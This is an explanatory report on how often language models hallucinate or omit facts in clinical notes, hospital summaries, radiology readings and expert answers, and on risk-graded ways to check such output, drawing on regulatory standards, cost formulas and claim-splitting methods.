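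The lowest rates are probably somewhat optimistic. Asgari and colleagues refined their prompts on the same kind of transcripts they used for scoring, and new consultations may bring problems the prompts do not cover. They also all worked for Tortus AI, which sells software for writing clinical notes.

Doctors' notes contain errors as well. Asgari and colleagues cite earlier research that found an average of one error and four omissions in each human-written note. The 450 model-written notes in their study averaged 0.4 hallucinations and 3.8 omissions, though different reviewers counted these. In the study's direct comparison, the clinicians' notes had slightly more hallucinations than the model's but fewer omissions.

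### From sentences to whole notes

Doctors sign whole notes, so the chance of an error anywhere in a note matters as well as the rate per sentence. If errors were independent, a 40-sentence note would have a 45% chance of containing at least one hallucination (1 − 0.9853⁴⁰) and a 23% chance of containing a major one. For a 29-sentence note, the average length in the study, the chance of at least one hallucination would be 35%.

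Errors are unlikely to be independent. The configuration that listed facts first produced 54 of the 191 hallucinations in 25 of the 450 notes. Treating those notes separately lowers the expected share of notes with a hallucination from 35% to 31%. Errors can also cluster within a note, for example when a mistake about a drug appears in both the history and the plan.

*Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Kornblith and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4 on summarizing 100 visits to the emergency department of the University of California, San Francisco. It found that 42% of the summaries contained a hallucination, 47% left out relevant information and 10% reported something inaccurately. Only 33% had none of these errors, compared with 10% for the older GPT-3.5-turbo. The errors scored an average of 0.57 out of 7 for potential harm,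 and only three scored 4 or more, the level at which permanent harm becomes possible.

Published hallucination rates for medical summaries range from 1.47% to 61.6%, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for such studies. Some of this spread comes from differences in the unit counted, since a rate of 42% per summary and 1.47% per sentence can describe similar performance. The 1.47% result, from Asgari and colleagues, is the lowest in the range, so it is not typical. The checklist also cites a review of 30 studies, only one of which analyzed the risk to patients.

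### Long patient records

A hospital record is harder to summarize than a consultation. It can contain hundreds of notes by different people and measurements that change from week to week, and software may give the model only some of those notes.

In 2026, Bodanki and colleagues evaluated, at seven hospitals, a summarizing tool built into the electronic record system Epic. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) reports the results of their preprint but does not name the underlying model. On average, the tool used 5.8% of a patient's available notes. Facts that appeared only in the unused notes could not reach the summary, but many hospital notes repeat each other, so the tool did not necessarily miss 94% of the information.

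An automated detector split 671 summaries into 40,452 small factual statements and flagged 11.79% of them as hallucinations, or about seven per summary. In validation on only five summaries, the detector disagreed with physicians on about 9 of 295 statements. At that rate, the true share of hallucinations would be nearer 9% if every disagreement was a false alarm, or nearer 15% if every one was a miss. The detector's error rate is uncertain because it comes from so few summaries. Yesil Science describes the flagged statements as fabricated, which is a stronger conclusion than an automated flag can support.

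The researchers also generated summaries a second time, and only 37.9% of the 385 pairs had the same meaning, so a doctor who has checked one version can't assume a regenerated one is equally sound. In a survey of the hospitals' clinicians, 45.9% said they were comfortable relying on the tool with little verification.

*Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation* (Nakano and Imura, 2026) examined drafts of discharge summaries that therapists at a hospital in Kyoto were using in routine work. The drafts came from Ubie, a commercial service that does not disclose its model. Nakano and Imura, both physical therapists, compared 11 drafts with the patients' records and found 19 hallucinations, 10 of them major, and one omission. Nine of the 11 drafts contained at least one error. The sample is small, and Nakano and Imura had also introduced the system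 they were evaluating.

Twelve of the 19 hallucinations put real information in the wrong context, typically by presenting an old measurement as the current one. For example, a patient who needed help to walk only on admission might be described as still needing it. These errors are easy to miss because the information does appear in the record, so a checker also has to check its date and whether a later entry replaced it. Six more were fabrications, such as illnesses the patient did not have, and five of those were major.

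The therapists may have found only one omission because they checked each statement in the draft against the record, which works well for finding false statements but not omissions. By contrast, Nakano and Imura cite a study by Biro and colleagues of two commercial products that write notes from recorded consultations. In a simulated clinic, 70% of the draft notes contained errors, and omissions made up 83% of the errors for one product and 54% for the other.

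The therapists corrected every draft before filing it, so the 19 hallucinations may not have reached the final records. Even with the corrections, the median time to complete a summary fell from 23 minutes to 10.

Models also confuse short details that look alike. *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* tested small models on reports of thrombectomy, a procedure that removes a clot from a blocked artery in the brain. Four of the models had hallucination rates of 23% to 25%. About 45% of the hallucinations gave the wrong side of the body for the vessel, and another 31% named the wrong vessel as reopened. Confusing left and right changes only one word and leaves the sentence just as fluent. Models can make similar errors with dates. In *Automated Brief Hospital Course Summarization in Cardiac Surgery*, surgeons gave the lowest possible correctness rating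 17 times, 14 of them to summaries with apparent errors in the number of days since surgery.

GPT-4 is now several generations old, and current models probably make fewer mistakes of this kind. TechTarget describes a ten-week pilot at Stanford in which 11 hospital physicians received nightly draft summaries from a system using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the researchers found a low potential for harm. In *Development and Clinical Evaluation of a Large Language Model–Based System*, clinicians reviewed 60 heart-scan reports rewritten for patients and found one hallucination. The model had inferred from an isolated fault in the heart's electrical conduction that the patient needed a pacemaker. One error in 60 reports is compatible with a true rate of up to about 9%, and this error could have frightened a patient or led to an unnecessary referral.

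At NYU Langone Health, senior physicians flagged more inaccuracies in AI-generated summaries than in physician-written ones, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*. Yet the trainee doctors who edited the drafts had changed less in the AI versions.

### Errors that start in speech recognition

Many note-writing tools use one program to transcribe speech and a language model to turn the transcript into a note, so a mistranscribed word can end up in the note as a clinical fact.

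Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Voice-Based Structured Nursing Documentation Using Automatic Speech Recognition and Large Language Models*, measured this at a hospital in Taiwan where nurses mix Mandarin with English medical terms. They had each of 327 recordings transcribed by people, by OpenAI's Whisper speech recognizer, and by a version of Whisper that the team had trained further on nurses' speech. GPT-4o wrote a structured nursing note from each transcript, then scored the notes by splitting them into claims and comparing each claim with the human transcript.

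| Source of the transcript | Transcription error rate | Unsupported claims | Notes with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | reference | 2.35% | 8.6% |
| Whisper, trained on nurses' speech | 6.67% | 2.51% | 8.0% |
| Whisper, original | 44.79% | 8.98% | 19.9% |

The language model added unsupported claims even when it worked from a human transcript. Recognition errors from the trained version of Whisper did not measurably change the rate of unsupported claims, but errors from the original version almost quadrupled it. The increase was much smaller than the transcription error rate might suggest, perhaps because many misheard words did not change a clinical fact or were left out of the note. The score ignores omissions, so it does not measure how much information the poor transcripts lost.

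A checker who compares a note with the machine's transcript will not find speech-recognition errors. If the recognizer transcribes "fifteen milligrams" as "fifty milligrams", the note will match the transcript, and only the recording, the nurse's memory or an implausible dose can reveal the mistake. The checker therefore needs to verify high-risk details, such as drug names and doses, against the audio or with the speaker.

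The rates in the table also depend on GPT-4o's judgment of its own notes, and a model may fail to flag a misreading that it would make itself. Su and colleagues acknowledge that they did not have nurses manually measure the accuracy of a sample. By August 2025, the hospital was producing 65,417 notes a month with the system. If 8% of drafts contained an unsupported claim, nurses would have had to catch about 5,200 such drafts that month.

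### Scans

Error rates are far higher when a model has to recognize the answer in a scan than when it only has to restate it from supplied text. *Visual Large Language Models in Radiology* (von der Stück, Vuskov and colleagues, 2026) tested seven AI systems on 180 X-ray, CT and MRI images. Each system saw every image twice, once with only a request for the most likely diagnosis and once with the patient's age, sex and symptoms added.

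Two radiologists judged the 2,520 readings and found a hallucination in 74.4% of them. They counted as a hallucination any finding that was not in the image and any mistake about the type of scan or body part. Almost all the hallucinations were invented findings. Gemini 2.0 had the lowest hallucination rate, at 51.7%, and Perplexity AI the highest, at 82.8%. Of the diagnoses, 17.3% were correct.

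Adding patient information to the prompt raised the share of correct diagnoses from 10.6% to 24.0% and lowered the hallucination rate from 81.4% to 67.4%. But the systems often justified their diagnoses with the symptoms in the prompt rather than anything in the image, so a correct diagnosis was weak evidence that a system had read the scan correctly. Consistency between the described findings and the diagnosis was also weak evidence, because Gemini 2.0 described findings that fitted its own diagnosis in 95.6% of cases, whether or not the scan showed them.

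The researchers used these systems between December 2024 and March 2025, and the developers have since released much stronger ones. Von der Stück and colleagues cite a test in which a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 76.0% on a radiology board examination with many images, above the average of 72.9% for human candidates. Examination questions are more structured than clinical work, so a hospital cannot infer from that score how often a current model would invent a finding. The single-image test also differed from normal practice, where a radiologist looks through a full series. Radiologists had picked the image that showed the problem most clearly, which should have made the task easier.

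### Contracts and technical documents

All the rates above come from health care, and law or engineering firms can't assume that theirs will be similar. But the same kinds of error can easily occur with their documents. Suppose a supply contract limits the supplier's liability to one year's fees, and a schedule at the back removes that limit for data breaches. A summary that mentions only the limit may contain no false sentence and still mislead a client whose data has leaked. Or suppose an amendment shortened the notice period from 60 days to 30. A summary that gives 60 days would be out of date even though the original contract supports it, just as the patients' records supported the old measurements in the Kyoto drafts.

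The firm can measure its own error rate with the procedure that Asgari and colleagues used. Two lawyers check every sentence of a summary against the contract, then go through the contract clause by clause for anything the summary left out, and a senior colleague settles disagreements. The second check takes longer but is needed to find the missing exception for data breaches.

Reviewers can save work by checking only a fixed list of fields. For a contract, the list might include the notice period, the liability limit and any exceptions to it. *Trial Files*, a project that summarizes clinical trials for doctors, compared 30 summaries with the published abstracts on seven points, including the sample size, the treatment and the main outcome. Whether omissions count against a summary depends on the scoring rule. One of the project's analyses counted a detail as accurate only if it was both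 present and correct, so omissions lowered the score. In its hallucination analysis, a missing detail could be marked "not applicable" instead of an error.

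## Setting the level of checking by the harm an error would do

Asgari and colleagues had two doctors review every note in their study. Few organizations could afford that for every draft a model writes, and most drafts don't need it. A wrong room number in a staff meeting summary wastes a few minutes of someone's time, while a wrong drug dose can kill. Someone has to decide how much checking an answer needs, preferably before anyone reads it, because readers recognize fewer errors in fluent text. The decision depends on the question and on what people will do with the answer, both of which the user knows in advance.

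### What the decision depends on

The level of checking depends first on severity, the harm that would follow if someone acted on a false statement. A claim has the same severity as whatever depends on it. In the apixaban answer, the creatinine clearance of 35 mL/min is not a recommendation, but the dose was based partly on it, so it needs as much checking as the dose.

The level of checking should also depend on how likely an error is. The HalluHard results showed that this likelihood varies widely with the field, the model and whether the model can search.

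The level of checking should also depend on how likely someone downstream is to notice the error in time. If a model recommended 50 mg of apixaban twice daily, a pharmacist would almost certainly question it. But if it recommended 5 mg twice daily, the usual dose, for a patient who needs less, a pharmacist who doesn't know the patient's weight and creatinine would have no reason to object. A plausible error therefore needs more checking than an absurd one. Errors that are likely to be noticed late also need more checking, since an auditor who finds a wrong filing deadline a month after it has passed can't prevent the client's loss.

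The last factor is whether anyone can undo the action. A programmer can usually restore the previous version of a website in minutes, but a deleted database with no backup is lost, and a missed limitation period usually ends a legal claim permanently.

How common an error is, how easily it is noticed and how much harm it would do can outweigh one another. A common programming error may need little extra checking if automatic tests will reveal it, while a rare dosing error needs extensive checking if the dose looks normal but would cause bleeding.

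### An audit that separated serious errors from the rest

Most published hallucination rates ignore severity, so an untraceable citation counts as much as an invented treatment. *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean* (Allaf and Ozcan, 2026) measures how much difference this makes. In May and June 2026, Allaf and Ozcan, both orthodontists, asked five models 100 questions about orthodontics. Each model answered every question once, without web search, which gave 500 answers.

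Forty-five of the questions contained something that does not exist. In 20 of these, the invented thing was the subject of the question. The other 25 were realistic clinical questions with one invented detail, such as a fictitious brand of braces listed among real ones. The audit had a firm standard for judging answers to these 45 questions, because no model can correctly describe the uses of a product that was never made. The remaining 55 questions contained nothing invented.

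Allaf and Ozcan sorted the errors into three severity tiers according to what a clinician who believed them might do:

- The clinical tier covers errors that could change a treatment, such as a detailed account of a treatment protocol that does not exist.
- The operational tier covers errors that waste time or money, such as the specifications of a nonexistent appliance that a clinic might try to order.
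- The epistemic tier covers errors that get in the way of checking, such as a citation that nobody can find or a finding credited to the wrong researcher.

Of the 500 answers, 449 (89.8%) contained at least one hallucination, but only 65 (13.0%) contained an error in the clinical tier. Fifty-seven of those 65 described an invented protocol as if it were real. Errors in the operational tier appeared in 98 answers (19.6%), and errors in the epistemic tier appeared in 420 (84.0%). One answer could fall into several tiers.

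| % of each model's 100 answers | Any hallucination | Clinical | Operational | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73 | 10 | 17 | 66 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85 | 11 | 15 | 69 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 95 | 15 | 23 | 91 |
| GPT-4o | 96 | 13 | 20 | 94 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 | 16 | 23 | 100 |

The best and worst models differed by 27 percentage points in their rate of any hallucination, but by only 6 points in the clinical tier. No two models differed significantly in that tier after correction for multiple comparisons. Citations explain much of the 27-point gap. Llama 3.3 gave 10.8 citations per answer and Opus 4.5 gave 3.0. Database searches found no record of about half of Llama 3.3's citations and 16% of Opus 4.5's. A buyer who chose a model by its overall hallucination rate would mostly be selecting for fewer and more accurate citations.

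The five models may still differ in safety, because with 100 questions the audit had only a 56% chance of detecting a real difference of 6 points. The gap in percentage points also shrank partly because clinical error rates were lower than overall hallucination rates. The relative gap grew, since Llama 3.3 hallucinated 1.4 times as often as Opus 4.5 overall but made clinical errors 1.6 times as often. Allaf and Ozcan write that the two measures rank the models differently, but in their figures only GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 change places.

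Clinical errors depended more on the question than on the model. They appeared in 60 of the 225 answers to questions with an invented element (26.7%) and in 5 of the 275 answers to the others (1.8%). The models also tended to make clinical errors on the same questions. Agreement between answers to the same question was 0.83 for clinical errors and 0.07 for hallucinations in general, on a scale where 0 means that these answers are no more alike than any others and 1 means that they always agree. If this holds elsewhere, sorting questions by risk would prevent more harm than switching between models of similar quality, and a second model would often make the same mistake as the first.

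However, the scoring rules exaggerate this pattern. An answer could count as describing an invented protocol only if the question had an invented element, so the audit could not detect protocols that a model made up in answer to an ordinary question. Under the rules, the tier also depends on what was invented. Among questions with an invented element, the clinical rate was 70% for those about skull measurements and the mechanics of moving teeth, where most inventions were protocols, concepts or equations. It was zero for questions about cases and landmark studies, where the inventions were citations, people or trials.

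The 13.0% is not an estimate of how often orthodontists get dangerous advice, because few real questions contain an invented element. If one question in 20 did, the same error rates would make about 3% of answers dangerous (0.05 × 26.7% + 0.95 × 1.8%). Stronger models have since replaced all five, which date from 2024 or 2025. Specialized dental tools and models with search may behave differently.

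The boundaries of the tiers are also disputable. Allaf and Ozcan drew them after their main analysis, and no outside clinician rated the individual answers. They put invented appliances in the operational tier, although a clinician who chose one over a suitable real appliance would be making a treatment error. Moving that category into the clinical tier raises the clinical rate from 13.0% to 24.8%. Across the six definitions they tried, the clinical rate ranged from 11.4% to 43.6%, so the overall hallucination rate was always at least twice the clinical rate.

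An organization that borrows this method should therefore write down its tiers before it counts errors, and get agreement on the tiers from people who would deal with the consequences of those errors. It should also not treat errors in the epistemic tier as harmless. An untraceable citation for a sound recommendation does not change treatment, but it leaves the reader unable to verify that the recommendation is sound.

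### How regulated industries match effort to risk

Regulators and engineers faced the same problem long before language models existed, because nobody can test every component of an aircraft or a power station as thoroughly as the most dangerous one. They usually assign each item a level and require a set of checks for each level.

**Drug applications.** In *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), the US Food and Drug Administration proposed a seven-step system of this kind for companies that use AI to produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. The company states the question the AI model will help answer, describes the model's role and rates the risk. It then plans how to show that the output is credible, carries out the plan, documents the results and decides whether the model is good enough for that role.

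The risk rating combines *decision consequence*, which is how bad the outcome of a wrong decision would be, and *model influence*, which is how much the decision rests on the model compared with other evidence. In one of the FDA's examples, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, and an AI model is the only basis for deciding which trial participants can go home after a dose instead of staying in hospital for 24 hours. Both ratings are high, so the risk is high. In another, a model checks images of vials for the right volume of an injectable drug. A wrong volume could lead to medication errors, so the consequence is high. But the manufacturer also measures a sample from every batch, so the model's influence is low and the overall risk is medium.

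For some low-risk models, the FDA may ask for only minimal information. For high-risk models, it may ask for everything on its list, including how the company trained and tested the model, as well as additional information. High-risk models also have to meet stricter performance criteria. If the evidence falls short, the company can test more rigorously, add safeguards, change its modeling approach, use other evidence to rely less on the model, or drop that use of the model.

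Bringing in other evidence also works for text. A doctor who works out the apixaban dose from the label before looking at the model's answer keeps the model's influence low. The consequence of a wrong dose is the same, but a mistake by the model is much less likely to cause one.

The framework is still a draft nearly two years after publication. Drug Discovery News' *FDA's action plan for AI in drug development* lists it as awaiting completion, and the FDA's overview, *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*, describes it as a draft. The overview adds ten guiding principles from January 2026 that the FDA developed with the European Medicines Agency. The FDA's commissioner and chief AI officer have left, and *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports uncertainty about how quickly the agency's AI plans will proceed. Even a final version would contain only nonbinding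 recommendations for companies.

**Aviation.** DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, has five levels. A safety assessment of the whole system sets the level before work on the software begins, according to how badly a failure could affect the aircraft. Each level has a list of objectives, such as showing that the tests cover the requirements. Under the FAA's *AC 20-115D* (2017), a circular from the US aviation regulator, developers should satisfy every objective for their level. Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance*, from a company that sells testing tools, gives these totals:

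| Level | Effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives needing independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 33 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 21 |
| C | Major | 62 | 8 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 5 |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 |

Ansys' *What is DO-178C* explains that independence means the person who verifies an item did not produce it. From level C to level A, the total number of objectives rises by about 15% in Rapita Systems' figures, while the number that need an independent verifier quadruples. Ansys, another software vendor, counts 30 independent objectives at level A instead of 33, but by its count too, independence increases much faster than the total. Checks of a model's legal analysis could follow the same pattern. For the most serious questions, a second lawyer who has not seen the model's reasoning may add more than another reading by the lawyer who wrote the prompt.

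IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic systems that prevent accidents, such as an automatic shutdown in a chemical plant. It has four safety integrity levels (SILs). A system that acts only when something goes wrong may fail in one in 10 to one in 100 of those emergencies at SIL 1, and in one in 10,000 to one in 100,000 at SIL 4. A person who did not work on the system can carry out the safety assessment at SIL 1, but a separate organization must do it at SIL 4.

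One IEC 61508 method for choosing a safety integrity level uses almost the same factors as a decision about checking text. Engineers consider how severe the consequences would be, how often people are in the danger zone, how likely the dangerous event is, and whether people could escape in time. A gas leak that sets off an alarm and leaves ten minutes to evacuate can need a lower level than one that kills without warning.

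Nuclear regulators use a *graded approach*, in which the amount of analysis and documentation should match the hazard. The US Department of Energy sorts its nuclear facilities into three hazard categories. In Category 1, where an accident could have significant consequences beyond the site, the operator must write a detailed safety analysis and the department must approve it. Facilities below Category 3 could cause only minor consequences and do not need that analysis, but they must still follow radiation protection rules.

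The categories reflect what a release of radioactive material could do if nothing contained it. An operator therefore can't move a dangerous facility into a lower category by promising that its filters will work. A similar rule would help with model-generated text. If a reviewer assumes that the pharmacist will catch any error, and the pharmacist assumes that the doctor has checked, a high-risk answer can pass with no real check.

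None of these systems was designed for text written by a language model. DO-178C and IEC 61508 cover software and equipment that developers can test before use, whereas a chatbot produces a new answer each time. The FDA's draft does not cover the use of AI to write a regulatory submission, unless this affects patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of a study.

Regulators are still developing rules for generated output. In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on the "unique risks" of generative AI (Reuter, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on generative AI regulations*). The agency is considering a competency-based approach to medical devices that use generative AI, according to *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, published by RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulatory affairs. In October, US and British officials were still working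 on frameworks for regulating generative AI, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*.

### When a check is worth its cost

Where the harm is mainly financial, a simple calculation can settle how much to spend. A check is worth its cost when:

error probability × share of errors caught × harm > cost of the check

Suppose a contractor uses a model to estimate the materials for a job. The estimate has a 5% chance of being wrong, a wrong estimate would cost 10,000 dollars, and a check would catch 80% of errors. The check then saves an average of 0.05 × 0.80 × 10,000 = 400 dollars. It is worth paying an engineer 150 dollars for an hour to do the check, but not worth paying a consultant 600 dollars who would catch no more errors.

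With the same figures, a second check saves less than the first. The first check lowers the chance of an error to about 1%. A second check that catches 80% of the remaining errors saves only 80 dollars, which is less than the cost of another hour of engineering time. The saving is even smaller if both checkers tend to miss the same mistakes.

The harm in the formula should exclude any harm that would be avoided even without the check. If a supplier would spot half of all wrong estimates before delivery, the check is worth 200 dollars instead of 400. If the contractor could return surplus materials for a fee of 500 dollars, the harm is 500 dollars and the check is worth 20 dollars.

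Cheap checks are nearly always worthwhile when an error would do great harm. If an error would cost $10,000, a $20 check that catches 80% of errors saves an average of $8,000 per wrong answer, so it pays for itself if more than one answer in 400 is wrong (20 ÷ 8,000 = 0.25%). Few people know their model's error rate accurately, but many can be confident that it is above 0.25%.

The formula leaves out the cost of false alarms. If the checker flags 10% of correct estimates and each false alarm costs 50 dollars in time to resolve, false alarms add an average of 0.95 × 0.10 × 50 = 4.75 dollars per estimate, which hardly matters here. False alarms would matter more in an emergency department, where they could delay treatment.

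The formula also does not account for whether the answer is safe to use after the check. The contractor still has a 1% chance of losing $10,000, which is an average loss of $100. If using the model saves less than $100 plus the cost of checking, the contractor would do better to prepare the estimate without it.

### Where the calculation breaks down

The formula is least useful for rare disasters, because the result depends on a probability that nobody can measure. Suppose a wrong load calculation could bring down a building and cause 500 million dollars of damage. A check that catches 80% of errors is worth 4,000 dollars if the chance of such an error is one in 100,000, and 400,000 dollars if it is one in 1,000. Telling those two probabilities apart would take thousands of calculations with known answers. An engineering firm can also recover from many small losses but not from one collapsed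 building, so the average loss is the wrong guide even if the probability is right. Both problems are good reasons to follow the aviation standard, which sets the level of checking by the consequences of a failure and does not lower it because the failure seems unlikely.

Some harms have no agreed price, although economists put values on deaths and injuries and governments use those values to decide on road safety measures. A hospital that skipped a 50-dollar check on a dose because the expected harm came to 45 dollars would have trouble defending the decision to the patient's family. Professional duties also apply regardless of the calculation. A lawyer who signs a court filing is responsible for the authorities it cites, even when reading them would cost more than the case is worth.

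An error would often harm someone other than the person who pays for the check. If a firm would have to pay only 1,000 dollars of a client's 10,000-dollar loss from a false statement, and it counts only its own losses, it will spend at most 40 dollars on checking instead of 400. The formula is fair only if the harm includes everyone's losses.

Reuse can also make the harm much larger than it first appears. A wrong dose in one patient's note affects only that patient, while the same error in a hospital's standard dosing table could affect hundreds, although checking the table takes about as much work as checking the note. The level of checking should therefore reflect every planned use of an answer, and an answer that moves from a private draft into a template needs a new decision about how much to check it.

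### Four levels of checking

The table below combines these ideas into a scheme that an organization could adapt. Nobody has tested this exact scheme, and the boundaries are judgments, as they were in the orthodontic audit. The starting level fits the worst realistic result of a false claim, assuming nobody notices the error. The level can drop by one if the action is easy to undo, or if a specific person or system will check the claim independently and has the information to do so. Level 4 never drops, because the remaining safeguards may fail too.

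At levels 1 and 2, the cost formula can justify more or fewer checks than those listed. A high likelihood of error is a reason to add checks, for example when a small model answers an obscure question from memory. At levels 3 and 4, the listed checks are a minimum, whatever the result of the formula. Where possible, the person who sets the level should be someone who would not save time by choosing a lower one.

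The apixaban answer starts at level 3, since the wrong dose could cause serious bleeding. It stays there because the dose looks normal to a pharmacist and nobody can undo a major bleed. The same answer would start at level 4 if the hospital wanted to use it as a dosing rule for all its patients.

| Level | Worst realistic result of a false claim | Example | Checks before anyone acts on it |
|---|---|---|---|
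| 1. Minor | Some wasted time | Summary of a staff meeting | The user reads it through and corrects anything that looks wrong. |
| 2. Moderate | A loss of money or work that the organization can absorb | Estimate of materials for a small job | The user opens the sources behind the main conclusions, repeats the key calculations and runs any code on test data. |
| 3. Serious | Injury to one person, loss of a legal right or a large financial loss | Drug dose for one patient; filing deadline | A qualified person who did not write the prompt compares every claim that affects the decision with a primary source, repeats every calculation and looks for omissions. That person records what they checked. |
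| 4. Catastrophic | Deaths, or serious harm to many people | Load calculation for a building; dosing rule for a whole hospital | All level 3 checks. Two qualified people also work out the answer separately before they see the model's version, and a reviewer from outside the team approves the result. If this is not possible, nobody uses the answer. |

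## Splitting an answer into claims and choosing which to check first

The four levels of checking apply to single claims, but a paragraph written by a model can contain several, such as a harmless background fact and a drug dose that could cause bleeding. A reviewer therefore needs a list of the claims in an answer before deciding how much work to spend on each. A person can write this list by hand for a short answer, or correct a first version written by a language model for a long one.

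### Making the list

The work has five steps:

1. Extract the claims. Go through the answer sentence by sentence and write down each statement that could be true or false. "The pump moves 40 liters a minute and meets the 2019 standard" contains two.
2. Make each claim understandable on its own. Replace words such as "it" and "this dose" with what they refer to. Add any condition from the question or the rest of the answer, such as the patient, the date or the country.
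3. Drop what nobody can check, such as encouragement, matters of taste and announcements of what comes next. A recommendation stays on the list if there is a standard to compare it with.
4. Keep claims that have no citation.
5. List what the answer should have said, and mark whatever is missing.

*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that identifies the relations within a sentence, such as cause, time, comparison and negation, before splitting it, so that the claims preserve them. For context, the program reads only the question and two sentences on either side, so it would miss a condition that appears a page earlier.

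The pipeline in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) also removes claims that repeat others or are irrelevant to the question. Removing repeats saves work, but dropping irrelevant claims is riskier in a safety check because a side remark about a drug can still do harm if someone acts on it.

A quick test of the finished list is whether it contains every number, date and name from the answer. *CREDENCE* (Tran, Mai and Le, 2026) automates this test because losing a single name or date can reverse the verdict on a claim. The test does not detect a number placed in the wrong claim, so someone still has to read the list.

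For the fifth step, the reviewer needs a source other than the answer. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of omissions in clinical notes, uses a program that extracts facts from the consultation transcript and attaches a supporting quotation to each. Comparing the note with those facts shows what the note omits. A clinician agreed that the quotation supported the fact in all ten cases sampled, but ten cases can't rule out a fairly high error rate. A question about a drug has no transcript, but the reviewer can compare the answer with the label's sections on dosage, interactions and contraindications instead.

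Applied to the apixaban answer, the procedure gives this table. The levels are those of the checking scheme above.

| | Claim, made understandable on its own | Citation | Level | Kind of check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Apixaban lowers the risk of stroke in nonvalvular atrial fibrillation. | None | 1, because the doctor has already chosen the drug | Look up the approved uses on the label |
| 2 | A woman of 82 who weighs 58 kg and has a creatinine of 1.6 mg/dL has an estimated creatinine clearance of 35 mL/min. | None | 3, because the dose rests on it | Recalculate with the Cockcroft-Gault formula |
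| 3 | In atrial fibrillation, apixaban needs a dose reduction only when creatinine clearance is below 30 mL/min. | 2023 guideline | 3 | Compare with the label, then see whether the guideline contains the rule |
| 4 | The recommended dose of apixaban for this woman is 5 mg twice daily. | None of its own | 3 | Apply the label's rule to her age, weight and creatinine |
| Missing | How itraconazole, which she also takes, affects the dose | None | 3 | Look up each of her drugs in the label's section on interactions |

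A reviewer who followed only the citations would check just claim 3. The extraction must keep the word "only" in that claim. Without it, the claim would roughly match the European product text, and a checker using that text could approve a claim that the answer never made.

### How small a claim should be

Most current methods derive from FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2023. It splits a biography into "atomic facts", short statements that each contain one piece of information, and reports the share that Wikipedia supports.

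Small claims are easier to judge than sentences. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) had two language models grade the same text. The graders agreed on 89% to 92% of claims but only 82% to 85% of sentences, probably because many sentences were partly right. In biographies by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, 72% of the claims were correct but only 46% of the sentences. Sentences in the study averaged about five claims, and a single error made the whole sentence count as incorrect.

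Splitting an answer into claims can lose their conditions and the links between them. For example, "The patient is tired because her potassium is low" splits into two claims, that she is tired and that her potassium is low. Both can be true while the explanation is wrong, and checking each claim separately would miss that error. The word "therefore" in the apixaban answer creates a similar link, although the error there is in the premises.

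Splitting too finely can also make automated checking less accurate. Magomere and colleagues tested the same 8-billion-parameter model with instructions from FActScore and from VeriScore, a 2024 method that keeps only checkable statements and leaves details such as time and place attached. With FActScore's instructions, the model produced an average of 22.9 claims per input, and the later verdicts scored 65.5 out of 100 on macro-F1, a measure of accuracy. With VeriScore's, it produced 8.3 claims and the verdicts scored 69.8. The version they trained themselves produced 8.1 claims and scored 71.8. A method that barely split the text, at 1.7 claims, scored about 65.9, although it used different models.

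The number of claims an answer is split into also changes the published error rate. An answer with one false statement has an error rate of about 4% if it is split into 23 claims and 12% if it is split into eight. Two studies that used different extractors can therefore report different error rates for equally accurate answers.

Medical answers depend heavily on conditions and links. Iqbal, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *MedSNIP*, regrouped 5,755 small claims from 276 medical answers into 2,524 larger units. They merged claims in three situations:

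- a list of properties that makes sense only as a set, such as the risk factors for a disease
- a chain of causes or conditions, such as a treatment threshold and the action it triggers
- a conclusion and the findings that support it

Claims stayed separate when a fact stood on its own, when the topic changed, or when several facts about one subject did not support a joint conclusion. The last rule keeps a false statement from being overlooked among true ones. Checking related claims merged into larger units found false claims at least as well as checking small units, with 24% to 73% fewer calls to the checking model. Chains of causes and conditions benefited most from merging.

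Iqbal and colleagues also had annotators judge each unit twice, once as a general medical statement and once for the patient or question at hand. The two judgments differed for 124 units, or 4.9%. The published error rates imply that roughly 100 of these were wrong in general but right in context, and roughly 20 were right in general but wrong in context. The second kind is especially dangerous because a textbook would seem to confirm the claim. For example, "The usual dose is 5 mg twice daily" is true of apixaban but wrong as advice for this patient. Annotators agreed only moderately on the judgments in context, so these counts are uncertain.

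Two methods from August 2026 are designed to keep both the detail and the context. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) stores a core fact with separate qualifiers. For example, "France has a population of 64.5 million" has one qualifier for the year and another for the exclusion of overseas departments. If only the year is wrong, the checker marks the year and not the whole claim. On biographies, its scores were slightly closer to human scores than VeriScore's, with 4% to 10% less error on average. For claim 3 of the apixaban answer, the core fact would be that apixaban needs a dose reduction and the qualifier would be "only when creatinine clearance is below 30 mL/min", so a checker could report that the error is in the qualifier.

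*ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses a sentence's structure to decide whether to check it as a whole or one connection at a time. It finds the pairs of things that the sentence connects, such as a drug and a disease, and maps them as a network. If every item is within three steps of every other, a language model judges the whole sentence at once. Otherwise, the model judges each connection separately with the full sentence in view, then searches again for evidence on any that remain unsettled.

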